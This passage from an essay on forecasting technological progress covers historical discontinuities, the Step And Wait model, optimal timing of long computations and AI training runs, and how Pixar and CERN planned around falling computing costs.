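where c is a constant. As the year approaches 1869, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the tonnage becomes infinite. A ship twice as large has a value of 1/tonnage³ one-eighth as big, so each doubling uses up seven-eighths of the time left. On this curve, a ship of any size at all is due by 1869, and no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years early. The Great Eastern's 400-year jump becomes one of 11 years by capacity, or 13 by weight on a similar curve.

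The other cases also depend on the curve, to varying degrees. The exponential figures for the cable and the superconductor in this table come from applying the same formula to the logarithms of the records.

| | Old record | New record | Years early, as published | Years early on another curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cable, 1858 | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 (linear) | about 200 (exponential) |
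| Nuclear bomb, 1945 | about 2 × TNT | about 4,500 × TNT | about 7,000 (exponential) | more than 3,000 |
| Superconductor, 1987 | 35 K | 93 K | 140 (linear) | about 34 (exponential) |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | 3,759 tons | 22,990 tons | 416 (exponential) | 11 (hyperbolic) |

The bomb was thousands of years early on any of these curves. The superconductor would not count as a century-sized jump on an exponential trend, and the Great Eastern would barely count as a jump on a hyperbola. Planners can't settle the matter by choosing the curve that best fits the past, since the hyperbola fitted well but implied an infinitely large ship eleven years later. No one built a ship longer than the Great Eastern for more than forty years.

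The owners of the steamship Great Eastern would have done better to forecast demand. Brunel had designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. It ran at a loss for years before a new company bought it and used it to lay the second transatlantic cable.

### Trends without a ten-year jump

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of more than ten years, including some where people might have expected one, so a famous invention is weak evidence of a jump. The amount of information that communication cables and optical fibres could carry grew smoothly. Penicillin did not cause a jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before the drug was widely available. Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the early records are too poor to be sure.

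Two of the smooth trends come from AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, put the rating four years ahead of the trend, and it is noticeable only because the rest of the trend was so regular. The other is the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012 and led many researchers to take up the method, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend.

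The chess result is much stronger evidence of smooth progress than the AlexNet one. AlexNet's contest had been running for only two years, so the past rate of improvement has to be estimated from a single year-to-year change. Like other benchmark scores, an error rate also has a fixed limit, here zero. If programs mislabelled 25% of photographs and had been improving by 2.5 percentage points a year, even a perfect program the following year would be only nine years early on a linear trend. The researchers tried two other ways of scaling the error rate and still found no ten-year jump, but with so little history they could hardly have ruled one out.

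### Steps and waits

Management researchers have reached a different view of progress by studying products on sale. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets. They found long periods with no improvement, broken by large steps, rather than the single S-shaped curve that many managers expected.

They and two colleagues later turned this pattern into a forecasting method in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). They used 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best product on sale by the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt or screen resolution. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

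Their model, Step And Wait, predicts how large the next step will be and how long it will take to arrive. In its simplest form, the predicted size for a technology that has already made n steps is

w × (its own average step) + (1 − w) × (the typical step of other technologies)

where w = Mn/(Mn + a − 1). Sood and colleagues estimate the constants M and a from all the technologies together. M is larger if each technology's steps are regular in size, and a is larger if the technologies resemble one another. A brand-new technology, with n equal to zero, gets the typical step of the others, and its own record counts for more as it grows longer. The model predicts waiting times in the same way. It expects incandescent lamps to become about 12% more efficient every twenty years or so, and magnetic storage to become about 42% denser every 15 months.

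To test the model, they hid the last five years of each record, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier data. They did the same with an exponential curve, as in Moore's law, three S-shaped curves, and a forecast of no change. They also made versions that used extra information, such as the number of competing technologies and how recently each had entered the market. The errors below are medians on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 is an error of about 22% and 0.45 is about 57%.

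| Forecast | Median error | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | (none) |
| S-shaped curves | 0.27 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.56 |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Step And Wait had the smallest median error, but with the extra information it was more accurate than the exponential curve for only 13 of the 25 technologies. For five of those, its error was zero to two decimal places, apparently because it predicted no improvement and there was none. It did poorly where performance changed a lot. Its forecasts for light-emitting diodes and laser printers were wrong by a factor of about four, which was slightly worse than the exponential curve for the diodes and considerably worse for the printers. On a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, the two methods tied at 7%, and the forecast of no change did slightly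 better, at 6%.

The test is therefore better evidence that waits are long than that the model can predict large steps. Knowing that waits are long is still useful to someone buying a printer or a lamp within the next few years, who may gain nothing by delaying. Sood and colleagues also suggest that their model could have helped Sony, which kept investing in cathode-ray monitors after liquid-crystal screens first overtook them in 1996. The published test does not show this, because it covers years when liquid-crystal screens had already won.

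Their steps are also much more common than the jumps AI Impacts looked for. A lamp that improves by its usual 12% after its usual twenty-year wait makes a step but no jump. If it improved by two steps at once, about 25%, it would make a jump of nearly twenty years. If magnetic storage made a double step, its density would double, but it would be only 15 months early. A ten-year jump in a slow technology can matter less to a buyer than a one-year jump in a fast one, so it helps to convert the years back into performance or money.

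### Jumps that people could see coming

Some of the largest jumps were visible years in advance. The Great Eastern stood half-built beside the Thames, and a dock company could have learned its dimensions long before the launch. When the ship later tore its hull on a rock, no dry dock in the United States was large enough to hold it. A dock company needed to know about this one ship and whether others like it would follow, but it didn't need to forecast the size of ships in general.

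The telegraph cables were public projects too, but their success was far less certain. Several attempts failed, and in 1865 the cable broke after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles. Once a ship brought a working cable ashore, people could begin sending messages within a day. A shipping company that carried urgent mail could therefore have known for years that a cable might take over this business, but not when it would happen.

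Other jumps were foreseeable to anyone who watched the right trend. Airplanes already flew about as fast as ocean liners in the first decade of the twentieth century, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two British airmen did so in 1919, the record for crossing speed rose by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, because it now reflected more than a decade of improvements in aircraft speed. Anyone tracking how far airplanes could fly could have seen this coming, even though past crossing speeds showed no sign of it.

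Grace makes a similar argument about the intercontinental missile, which was about 500 years ahead of the trend in 1957. Such a missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range determines its speed. On a flat Earth with no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees with range R would have a ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is gravitational acceleration. For 1,600 miles, this is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's record for crossing the Atlantic flew at 288 knots, in 1945. Any missile that could cross the ocean had to be fast, so a defence planner who saw the range of rockets growing could have predicted a jump and its rough size without knowing the exact year.

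Outsiders had much less evidence for predicting the bomb and the superconductor. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission when the United States began a huge secret project to build a bomb. People inside the project could plan for the bomb, but most military planners could not. The superconductor surprised even specialists, whose theory had seemed to rule it out, though the first ceramic had shown them about a year earlier that the theory was wrong.

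A laboratory that needed a superconducting magnet in 1985 would have had to cool it with liquid helium. Liquid nitrogen was much cheaper, but no known material superconducted at its temperature, 77 K, and at the previous rate of progress none would for more than a century. The discovery of such a material in 1987 proved that forecast badly wrong. Buying the helium system was still not a mistake, because the laboratory had experiments to run and no reason to delay them for a discovery that nobody expected.

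## When to start a long computation

Someone planning a long calculation in the 1990s was in a better position than the laboratory with the helium magnet, because people knew roughly when faster computers would arrive. If a calculation would take years on a current machine, waiting and then buying a faster one for the same money might give the answer sooner. Pixar once postponed a film for much the same reason. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out how long to wait. They wrote the paper partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

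### The 26-month rule

They assumed that the computing speed a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months, and that the owner buys one machine and keeps it until the job ends. Suppose the job would take N months on a machine bought today. If the owner waits s months before buying, the job will finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. The first term is the delay and the second is the running time on the faster machine. To find the best delay, take the slope of this expression with respect to s and set it to zero:

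1 − (ln 2 / 18) × N × 2^(−s/18) = 0

which gives

N × 2^(−s/18) = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26.0

The left-hand side is the running time on the new machine. The owner should therefore wait until the job would take 26 months, and then start. Each month of delay shortens the running time by a little under 4%. For a 26-month job, that saves about one month, which only just makes up for the delay. For a shorter job, it saves less than a month, so the owner should start at once.

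Solving for s gives the best delay for a longer job:

s = 26.0 × ln(N / 26.0)

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine. The best delay is 12 months. The job then runs for 26 months and finishes at about month 38, which is 3.25 months earlier than if the owner had started immediately. The savings are much larger for very long jobs:

| Running time on today's machine | Best delay | Job finishes |
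|---|---|---|
| 24 months | none | month 24 |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | month 38 |
| 60 months | 22 months | month 48 |
| 120 months | 40 months | month 66 |

The owner of the 41.2-month job doesn't have to time the start exactly. With any delay between 6 and 18 months, the job finishes within about three weeks of the earliest possible date. Even after waiting 26 months, the owner would finish no later than someone who started on the first day.

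The speed of progress matters much more. The 26-month threshold is the doubling time divided by ln 2, so if computers double in speed every two years, it rises to about 35 months. The best delay for the 41.2-month job then falls to six months, and the saving shrinks to a little over two weeks. An owner who underestimated the doubling time by six months would therefore gain very little by waiting.

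### The same growth in one step

The rule also depends on whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Suppose speed stays flat for 36 months and then quadruples. That is still two doublings in 36 months, the same average growth as before. The table shows when the 41.2-month job finishes under several plans.

| Plan | Smooth progress | One fourfold step at month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now and keep the machine | month 41.2 | month 41.2 |
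| Wait 12 months, then buy | month 38.0 | month 53.2 |
| Wait 36 months, then buy | month 46.3 | month 46.3 |
| Buy now and replace the machine once | month 29.6 | month 37.3 |

If the owner can buy only one machine, they should wait a year on the smooth path but start now on the stepped path. On the stepped path, waiting a year would only delay the result by a year. Waiting for the new machine would also be a mistake, because a job started now would be nearly finished by the time the new machine arrived.

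Starting now when progress is smooth delays the finish by 3.25 months, while waiting a year when progress is stepped delays it by 12 months. An owner who is choosing between these two plans and wants the earliest finish on average should wait only if the chance of smooth progress is above about 79%.

An owner who can afford a second machine should start now, whether progress is smooth or comes in one step. The only difference is when to replace the first machine, which is month 17 if progress is smooth and month 36 if it comes in one step. Buying two machines costs twice as much, and the owner must be able to move a half-finished calculation from one to the other.

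The date of the step matters too. If a fourfold step is due in m months, someone buying a single machine should wait for it only if the job would take more than 4m/3 months on today's machine. That threshold is four years if the step is 36 months away, but only eight months if the step is six months away. In the second case, the buyer should wait even for many jobs that they would start at once under the 26-month rule.

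### A step on an unknown date

Often nobody knows when the next step will come. Suppose the fourfold steps arrive every 36 months on average, with the same chance at every moment. If the owner of the 41.2-month job waits for the first step, the job will finish at month 46.3 on average, the same as if the step were certain to come at month 36. Waiting has a 58% chance of finishing the job sooner than starting now, but it takes longer on average because the step can come very late.

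The same reasoning gives a general rule. If each step multiplies speed by f, and steps come every g months on average, the chance of a step in the next month is about 1/g. A step would save N × (1 − 1/f) months of running time. Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected saving from a month's delay is more than a month, so the job must be longer than

g / (1 − 1/f)

months. All four rows below have the same average growth, one doubling every 18 months.

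| Kind of progress | Shortest job worth delaying |
|---|---|
| Smooth | 26 months |
| Doublings, every 18 months on average | 36 months |
| Fourfold steps, every 36 months on average | 48 months |
| Sixteenfold steps, every 72 months on average | 77 months |

People who expect technology to advance in jumps usually have more reason to start a computation of fixed size than to wait, unless they know a jump is close. A machine four times as fast removes 75% of the original running time, but another fourfold improvement can remove only a further 19%, because only 25% is left. A few large jumps therefore save less time, on average, than many small improvements that add up to the same growth.

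If the owner can replace the machine when the step arrives, the owner has even more reason to start. The 41.2-month job then finishes at about month 29 on average, although there is roughly a one in three chance that no step comes before the job ends.

### Firms that buy a technology once

A firm choosing when to adopt a new production technology has a similar problem, except that it wants profit and has no fixed amount of work to finish. Under the simplest method, the net present value (NPV) rule, the firm adds up the future profits from buying, giving less weight to later years, and buys as soon as the total exceeds the cost plus the profits it would give up. The rule leaves out the possibility of buying something better later.

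Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues (2017), in *Disruptive Innovation in a Declining Market*, give a formula that shows what this leaves out. In their model the level of the best available technology jumps by u at random moments, on average λ times a year. The firm can buy once, at a cost of I, and then earns z a year for every unit of the level it bought. If its present profit, P, is steady and its discount rate is r, it should buy once the level reaches

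(P + rI)/z + λu/r

The first term is the level at which a buyer following the NPV rule would buy. The second is the extra improvement the buyer should wait for.

Suppose a firm earns $50,000 a year and could instead earn $10,000 a year per unit of a technology's level by buying that technology for $50,000. At a discount rate of 10%, the firm would buy at level 5.5 under the NPV rule. But if the technology gains a quarter of a unit a year on average, the firm should wait until level 8. At that level, another year's delay would cost $30,000 in profit and save $5,000 in interest, for a net loss of $25,000. The average improvement over that year would add $2,500 a year forever, which is worth $25,000 today. This only offsets the loss, so the firm has no more reason to wait.

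The threshold in this formula depends on the frequency and size of the jumps only through their product, λu, the average speed of progress. A jump of 0.25 units every year therefore gives the same threshold as a jump of 2.5 units every ten years. A firm in this position needs a good estimate of the speed, but can ignore whether progress is smooth.

The result depends on profit rising in proportion to the level of technology. Hagspiel and colleagues also consider profits that rise faster or slower than that, and in those cases the size of the jumps matters. For the same average rate of progress, their equation gives a higher threshold for rare, large jumps if profit rises faster, and a lower one if it rises slower. The long computation resembles the second case, because each further gain in speed saves less time than the one before.

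### Upgrading later

Farzin and colleagues had earlier found that a firm that can buy only once should adopt more slowly than the NPV rule implies. They also concluded that a firm that can switch technologies several times should follow the NPV rule for every switch except the last. This sounds reasonable, since a firm that can switch again does not give up the next improvement by buying today.

The economist Ulrich Doraszelski showed in 2001 that this was an error. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains that the threshold stays above the NPV level for any limited number of switches. Each purchase uses up one of the remaining switches, so the firm has some reason to wait for a better technology even when it can upgrade later.

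Many real buyers can buy again whenever they are willing to pay. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) compares the NPV rule with two models, one that allows a single purchase and one that allows repeat purchases. When repeat purchases are possible, a buyer should always take a machine that pays for itself before the next chance to buy, because by then the buyer is already better off and owns a better machine. A buyer limited to one purchase might have to turn down the same machine and wait for a better one.

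People are usually more willing to buy now if they can upgrade later, but there are exceptions. In an example adapted from Smith and Ulu, a firm has three years left in business and a program that earns it $1 million a year. It can buy a replacement today for $3 million that earns $2.8 million a year. Next year a free program will be available that earns $2 million a year, and in the final year another free one will earn $3 million. If the firm can switch only once, it should buy today, for a total of $5.4 million, compared with $5 million if it waits. If it can switch repeatedly, it should wait and take both free programs, for a total of $6 million, compared with $5.6 million if it buys today and switches again in the final year.

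### Breakthroughs and refinements

In *Innovations, improvements, and the optimal adoption of new technologies* (2004), Doraszelski separated two kinds of progress that earlier models had treated as one: the arrival of a new technology and its further improvement. Firms may do well to wait until others have refined a breakthrough before adopting it.

The formula from the previous example shows why, though it is simpler than his model. Suppose a breakthrough lifts the technology from level 4 to level 8. If progress then continues at a quarter of a unit a year, the firm should buy at once. If the breakthrough instead starts a period of refinement at half a unit a year, the threshold rises to 10.5 and the firm should wait another five years. The right decision after a jump therefore depends on how fast the technology improves afterwards. The superconductors of 1987 were an example of a jump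 followed by a few years of much faster progress.

Doraszelski argued that refinement may explain a delay in the American steel industry. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, in 1949. According to Hoppe, the first major American producer adopted it only in 1964. Four years later the furnaces made up 12.2% of the country's steel capacity, and by 1980 about 80%. The delay fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because steelmakers may also have doubted that the furnace would be profitable, or waited to see how it worked for their competitors. Other models that Hoppe surveys predict delays for those reasons.

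### How long to train an AI model

Developers train a large AI model in one very long computation, called a training run, on thousands of chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied much the same reasoning to training runs in *The longest training run*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They fixed the deadline instead of the amount of work, and asked when a developer should start to get the most compute for its money by then. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them.

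If price-performance grows at a continuous rate of g a year, a run that starts L years before the deadline gets compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g, which is the astronomers' rule again, since 18/ln 2 months is 1/g for an 18-month doubling time. A longer run would lose to a competitor who started later with better equipment. For AI chips, Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years, so g is 0.281 and the limit is about 43 months. (At that rate of progress, the astronomers' 41.2-month job should start immediately.)

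Chips are not the only thing that improves. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, and a developer who waits may also have more money to spend. Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth rates of 0.541 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets. The limit is one divided by the sum of whichever rates apply:

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
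| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, if the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row, added in May 2026, needs a longer formula. A developer who can add chips during the run loses less by starting early, because money that arrives later can still buy new chips for the run. The algorithm is harder to change partway through, so the prospect of better algorithms is still a reason to wait.

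In 2025 Epoch AI revised the estimate for chips and algorithms from 1.2 years to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Almost all of the change came from algorithms. Their estimated rate of improvement rose from about 1.7 times a year, a 2022 figure based on image recognition research, to 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6. The rate for chips rose only from about 1.32 to 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI left rising budgets out of its main estimate because it thought developers could add newly bought chips during a run. Using the new rates in the longer formula from 2026, with the old growth in budgets, lowers the limit to between six and seven months.

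These limits do not apply to developers who rent a small share of a cloud company's chips. They can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues considered this case only briefly because they were interested in the largest runs.

### Whether developers behave this way

All these estimates assume smooth progress, although new chips arrive in generations. Sevilla and colleagues thought these jumps would sometimes change the best length by a few months, and Epoch AI did not expect them to change its conclusions much. But the effect on any one developer can be large. Suppose a new generation comes out every two years and is 1.82 times as good, which matches the average growth of 1.35 times a year. A developer with a deadline nine months away should wait for the next generation only if it will arrive within about four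 months. At a random point in the two-year cycle, the chance of that is about one in six.

The overall limit is less sensitive to steps in hardware, because it now depends mostly on algorithms. If chips did not improve at all, algorithms improving threefold each year would still give a limit of about 11 months. Epoch AI is therefore probably right that these steps make little difference to it, provided that algorithms improve fairly smoothly.

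There is better evidence that the theory doesn't describe what developers do. In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch AI's researchers tested it on 95 past training runs. If developers had been weighing better chips against more time, they should have used recent chips. On average they used chips released two and a half years earlier, which gave them only about half as much computing speed per dollar as the best available. The largest runs used even older chips. Longer runs should also have tended to use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, but the student found this pattern only in 2016, a year with just four runs.

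Developers of open AI models told the student that they rarely planned around future hardware, because large jumps made it too hard to predict. A company can also use its chips for other work after a run, whereas the theory counts their full price as a cost of that one run. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone chose a run's length by this method.

The limits could still hold. The longest of the 95 runs took six months, which was longer than the tightest limit then in use (5.4 months) but well within the others. Developers who want to beat their competitors to a release have a reason to keep runs short, whatever they think about chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect competition to enforce the limits, since a developer whose runs are far too long will fall behind. The data fit this explanation and many others, because so few runs came near a limit.

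Newer models will provide a stricter test. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, it would reach the revised limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If developers stop lengthening their runs, they will have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate.

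## Pixar and CERN: two plans built on cheaper computers

The astronomers and the AI developers could start work on computers already on sale. Other projects need more computing power than their owners can afford today, so the owners have to rely on a forecast of computer prices. Pixar, the studio that made the first fully computer-animated feature film, waited until computers were cheap enough for the film it wanted to make. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, can't wait in the same way because it has a schedule to meet. Its upgraded machine will produce far more data than before, but its budget is fixed, so it has to fit the work to whatever computers the budget buys.

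### Ten times better every five years

Ed Catmull finished his studies at the University of Utah in 1974, hoping to make an animated film by computer. In Communications of the ACM's *A Conversation with Ed Catmull*, he recalled that he had expected it to take ten years and that it took about twenty. He soon moved to the New York Institute of Technology, where Alvy Ray Smith joined him in 1975. Catmull says in Cesium's *Ed Catmull on the Metaverse* that the institute's equipment for storing one colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels cost $180,000.

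Both men later went to Lucasfilm, the company behind *Star Wars*. When a rival team bought a Cray supercomputer for about $10 million, the two men estimated that a feature film would need 100 of them, costing about $1 billion, and decided not to buy one. Catmull thought the cost of computing would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

To judge how long that would take, they used a rule that Smith (1998), in *The Stuff of Dreams*, puts as "10× in 5": everything good about computers gets ten times better every five years. This is growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months, the rate the astronomers assumed for their 26-month rule. If computing is too expensive by a factor of F, the wait in years is

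5 × log₁₀ F

so a factor of ten means five years and a factor of a hundred means ten. The logarithm makes the rule forgiving about costs. If a film turns out to need twice as much computing as its makers thought, they have to wait only another 18 months.

The rule was probably a little optimistic about speed alone. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also gives a tenfold rise every five years, but only "by some metrics". *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008), a study for Microsoft Research, reports that the speed of a single processor rose by 40% to 50% a year. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes 5.7 to 6.8 years.

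### The film that Pixar did not make

In the mid-1980s a large Japanese company offered to pay for a film about the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend. The Lucasfilm group spent months on negotiations and story meetings, and the animator John Lasseter designed characters. Smith worked out the film's cost in detail only after that, according to *Pixar Myth No. 3*, a page on his website. He told Johnson, in *Pixar's Co-Founders Heard 'No' 45 Times Before Steve Jobs Said 'Yes'*, that computers still fell short by a factor of ten. By his rule, closing that gap would take about five years. He backed out of the deal in 1986, just as the group was leaving Lucasfilm to become Pixar.

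They also had about forty people to pay. They set up Pixar as a hardware company to sell an image-processing computer they had designed at Lucasfilm. The computer cost $135,000 and needed an expensive workstation to run, according to the Computer History Museum. Some 45 investors and companies turned them down before Steve Jobs, who had recently left Apple, agreed to fund the company. The hardware business failed. Smith told the Preposterous Universe podcast that Pixar ran out of money about three times, and that each time Jobs put in more money in exchange for some of the employees' shares. In 1991 Disney agreed to pay for a film, and *Toy Story* came out in 1995.

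Smith says Disney arrived right on schedule, but the match is less exact than that suggests. The five years end when a contract was signed. By the time *Toy Story* came out in 1995, nine years had passed, and computing should have improved about sixtyfold under his rule. Comparing one contract with another is fair, since the Japanese film would also have taken years to make. But nobody tested whether *Toy Story* would have been affordable in 1989, or would still have been too expensive in 1991 if Pixar had needed to finish it quickly. Its frames took an average of seven hours each on the best workstations of the time. An 80-minute film has about 115,000 frames, which would have taken one such machine about 92 years.

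### What the trend left open

The trend gave Pixar's founders a rough date and a good reason not to start in 1986. It helped much less with the rest of the plan, because faster computers alone would not solve several things that Catmull could list and nobody knew how to do well, including modelling, animation and simulation. Pixar's programmers spent part of the wait developing RenderMan, a language for describing how surfaces look, while Lasseter's team learned its craft by making short films.

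Pixar also needed a partner, and forecasting computer prices could not get it one. Smith and Catmull had visited Disney almost every year since the 1970s without success. After new managers took over at Disney, Smith spent about 18 months negotiating a contract for a system that let the company colour its hand-drawn films by computer. The system worked well, and the two companies came to trust each other.

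The trend even made the wait harder to pay for. Pixar's founders had planned to live off sales of their computer, which people bought because ordinary machines were too slow for serious work on images. But the progress the founders were waiting for also improved their competitors' machines. Smith recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alvy Ray Smith* (2010) that workstations from Sun and Silicon Graphics soon caught up, and customers then had no reason to buy Pixar's.

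Almost all of this comes from the people who succeeded. Smith wrote his account partly to correct stories that gave Jobs the credit. His memory for dates isn't perfect either, as he first put the Disney deal in 1984 or 1985 on the podcast, then corrected it to 1991, the year Catmull gives in Fortune (2014). Smith told A113Animation (2012), in *Alvy Ray Smith, Pixar Co-founder*, that buying the Cray had doomed his rivals, but that luck might have favoured them instead. Another group could have made the same calculation, failed to find a patient investor, and closed in 1988 without anyone recording its forecast.

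Turning down the Japanese film would have been right whether computers improved smoothly or in jumps, because it was far too expensive that year. But smooth progress helped Pixar survive until the next chance, because the founders could estimate how long their money had to last, and even so they nearly ran out. If the tenfold gain had instead come in one jump, five years away on average but with the same chance at every moment, Pixar would have had a 37% chance of still waiting after five years and a 14% chance after ten.

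### A forecast that chip makers worked to meet

Computers improved so regularly partly because many companies planned to improve them on the same dates. Chip making involves a long chain of suppliers. A silicon wafer spends three months in the factory and goes through about 1,000 steps, according to *Computing Technology and Market Evolution* (Panzer-Steindel, 2024), a talk by the chief technology officer of CERN's IT department. A machine that prints finer patterns is useless until other firms can supply the chemicals, masks and design software to go with it. If one supplier is two years late, the rest have spent their money too early.

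In 1992 the American chip industry began to coordinate these dates through a published roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. Engineers from competing companies wrote it together. They set out, up to fifteen years ahead, how small the parts of a chip should be each year and what every kind of supplier would have to deliver. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where to work. A supplier that missed a date risked losing its customers to one that met it. The forecast came true partly because thousands of companies used it to decide when to be ready.

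The roadmap can't explain the progress that Pixar relied on, because the first edition appeared after Disney had agreed to pay for *Toy Story*. Chip makers already treated Moore's law as a target by then, and sales helped pay for further progress. Catmull describes a cycle in which cheaper chips attracted more users, whose purchases paid for the next factories. According to Larus, faster processors let programmers add features, which made programs slower, so customers wanted even faster processors.

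### The end of rising clock speeds

A roadmap can coordinate companies only while they can keep improving the technology. By the mid-2000s chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer make each processor much faster. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Intel's 8080 of 1974 ran at 2 million steps a second and its Core 2 Duo of 2006 at 2.93 billion. According to *Sustainable Computing in an Era of Rising Hardware Costs*, by Atzori, Fisk and Girone, clock speeds rose about a hundredfold every fifteen years until 2005, but only two- or threefold in the following twenty years. At the old rate they would have risen about 460-fold in those twenty years.

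The cause was heat. The power that a chip uses is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor needs per volt. Suppose engineers make every part 1.4 times smaller. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each with 1.4 times less capacitance. If the voltage also falls by a factor of 1.4, the clock can run 1.4 times faster and the total power stays the same. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, gave buyers faster chips for decades without extra cooling. It failed when the parts became so small that engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step. With the voltage fixed, the same change doubles the power. Cooling a chip with anything but air was expensive, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, so manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds.

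They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years, so a plot of it would have shown no break. The yearly gain in computer performance had slipped from about 50% between 1985 and 1996 to 41% between 1996 and 2004, but that small drop gave little warning that the gains for a single processor were about to end.

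Software makers had counted on those gains. The minimum hardware Microsoft recommended for Windows had grown at about the same rate as the number of transistors. Programmers had moved to languages that were easier to use but needed more computing. In a small test, Larus wrote the same one-line program in an old language and a newer one, and the newer version used about five times as much memory. Improvements in compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, could not make up for lost hardware progress because they made software only about 4% faster a year.

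To benefit from several cores, programmers have to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time. If a fraction p of a program's work can be split in this way across n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/n)

which is known as Amdahl's law. A software company in 2004 might have planned a product for 2010, expecting processors to double in speed every two years and so become eight times as fast. Suppose it got eight cores of unchanged speed instead. If its program could not be split at all, it gained nothing. If 80% of the work could be split, the program ran 3.3 times as fast, and at 99% it ran 7.5 times as fast. The company could rewrite the program, but that took time and skilled staff that the original plan had not included.

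Pixar's kind of work suffered much less, since different cores can work on different frames. Particle physicists were also fairly lucky, because they can analyse each collision separately. They usually ran a separate copy of the program on every core, and each copy needed its own memory.

### CERN's flat budget

CERN's Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together, and physicists in many countries analyse the results on a shared network of computing centres. An upgrade will greatly increase the number of collisions. Bird (2014), a CERN computing manager, expected yearly data volume to grow from about 25 petabytes to 400 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The agencies that pay for the computers had no plans to raise their spending to match. WLCG (2020), a strategy document from the organisation that runs the network, describes a "flat-budget" scenario in which spending stays at its present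 level, probably without adjustment for inflation.

Under a flat budget, computing capacity can grow only as fast as price-performance. If that improves by a fraction g each year, then after t years the same money buys (1 + g)^t times as much. Small differences in g add up:

| Yearly gain | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach 6.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 10 |
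| 15% | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 13 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 19 |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 37 |

Bird assumed a gain of 20% a year for processors and 15% for disks and tape. The storage industry's roadmap expected 20% for disks, but he warned that even 15% might be too high, because disk costs were no longer reliably halving every 18 months. On these assumptions, and with no change in how the physicists worked, the upgraded collider would need two to three times the disk storage and three to five times the processing power that a flat budget could buy.

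By 2020 the planners had cut the assumed gain to 10% a year for processors, disks and tape. WLCG estimated past gains at 20% to 25% a year and expected 5% to 10% in future. Over ten years, gaining 10% a year instead of 20% cuts what the same budget buys by a factor of 2.4. That alone, without any machine or supplier failing, would have increased Bird's shortfall in processing from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 7–12. By the measure used for jumps, a planner who expected 20% and got 10% would be nine years behind after a decade.

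In 2024 Panzer-Steindel raised the assumption for CERN's own estimates back to 20% a year, because processors and disks had both improved by about that much on average over the previous five years. The last two of those years had been much worse, and disk storage had even become more expensive. He calculated that assuming 10% would change the result for 2029 by a factor of 1.8, which matches seven years of compounding, while five years would give about 1.5. A planner who updates the rate from recent years can easily move between 10% and 20%, and over a long plan that difference creates more uncertainty about cost than most other factors do.

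Roadmaps helped CERN less than they had helped chip makers. Disk manufacturers had expected a new recording method to give them 100-terabyte drives by 2023 or 2024, but the first 30-terabyte drives appeared only in early 2024. Panzer-Steindel estimated that the technology was about seven years behind schedule. For processors, the technical plans for the next ten years looked sound, but the cost of making each transistor was rising with each new generation, so a buyer who relied on those plans could misjudge future costs even if the plans proved right.

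### Less work for the same money

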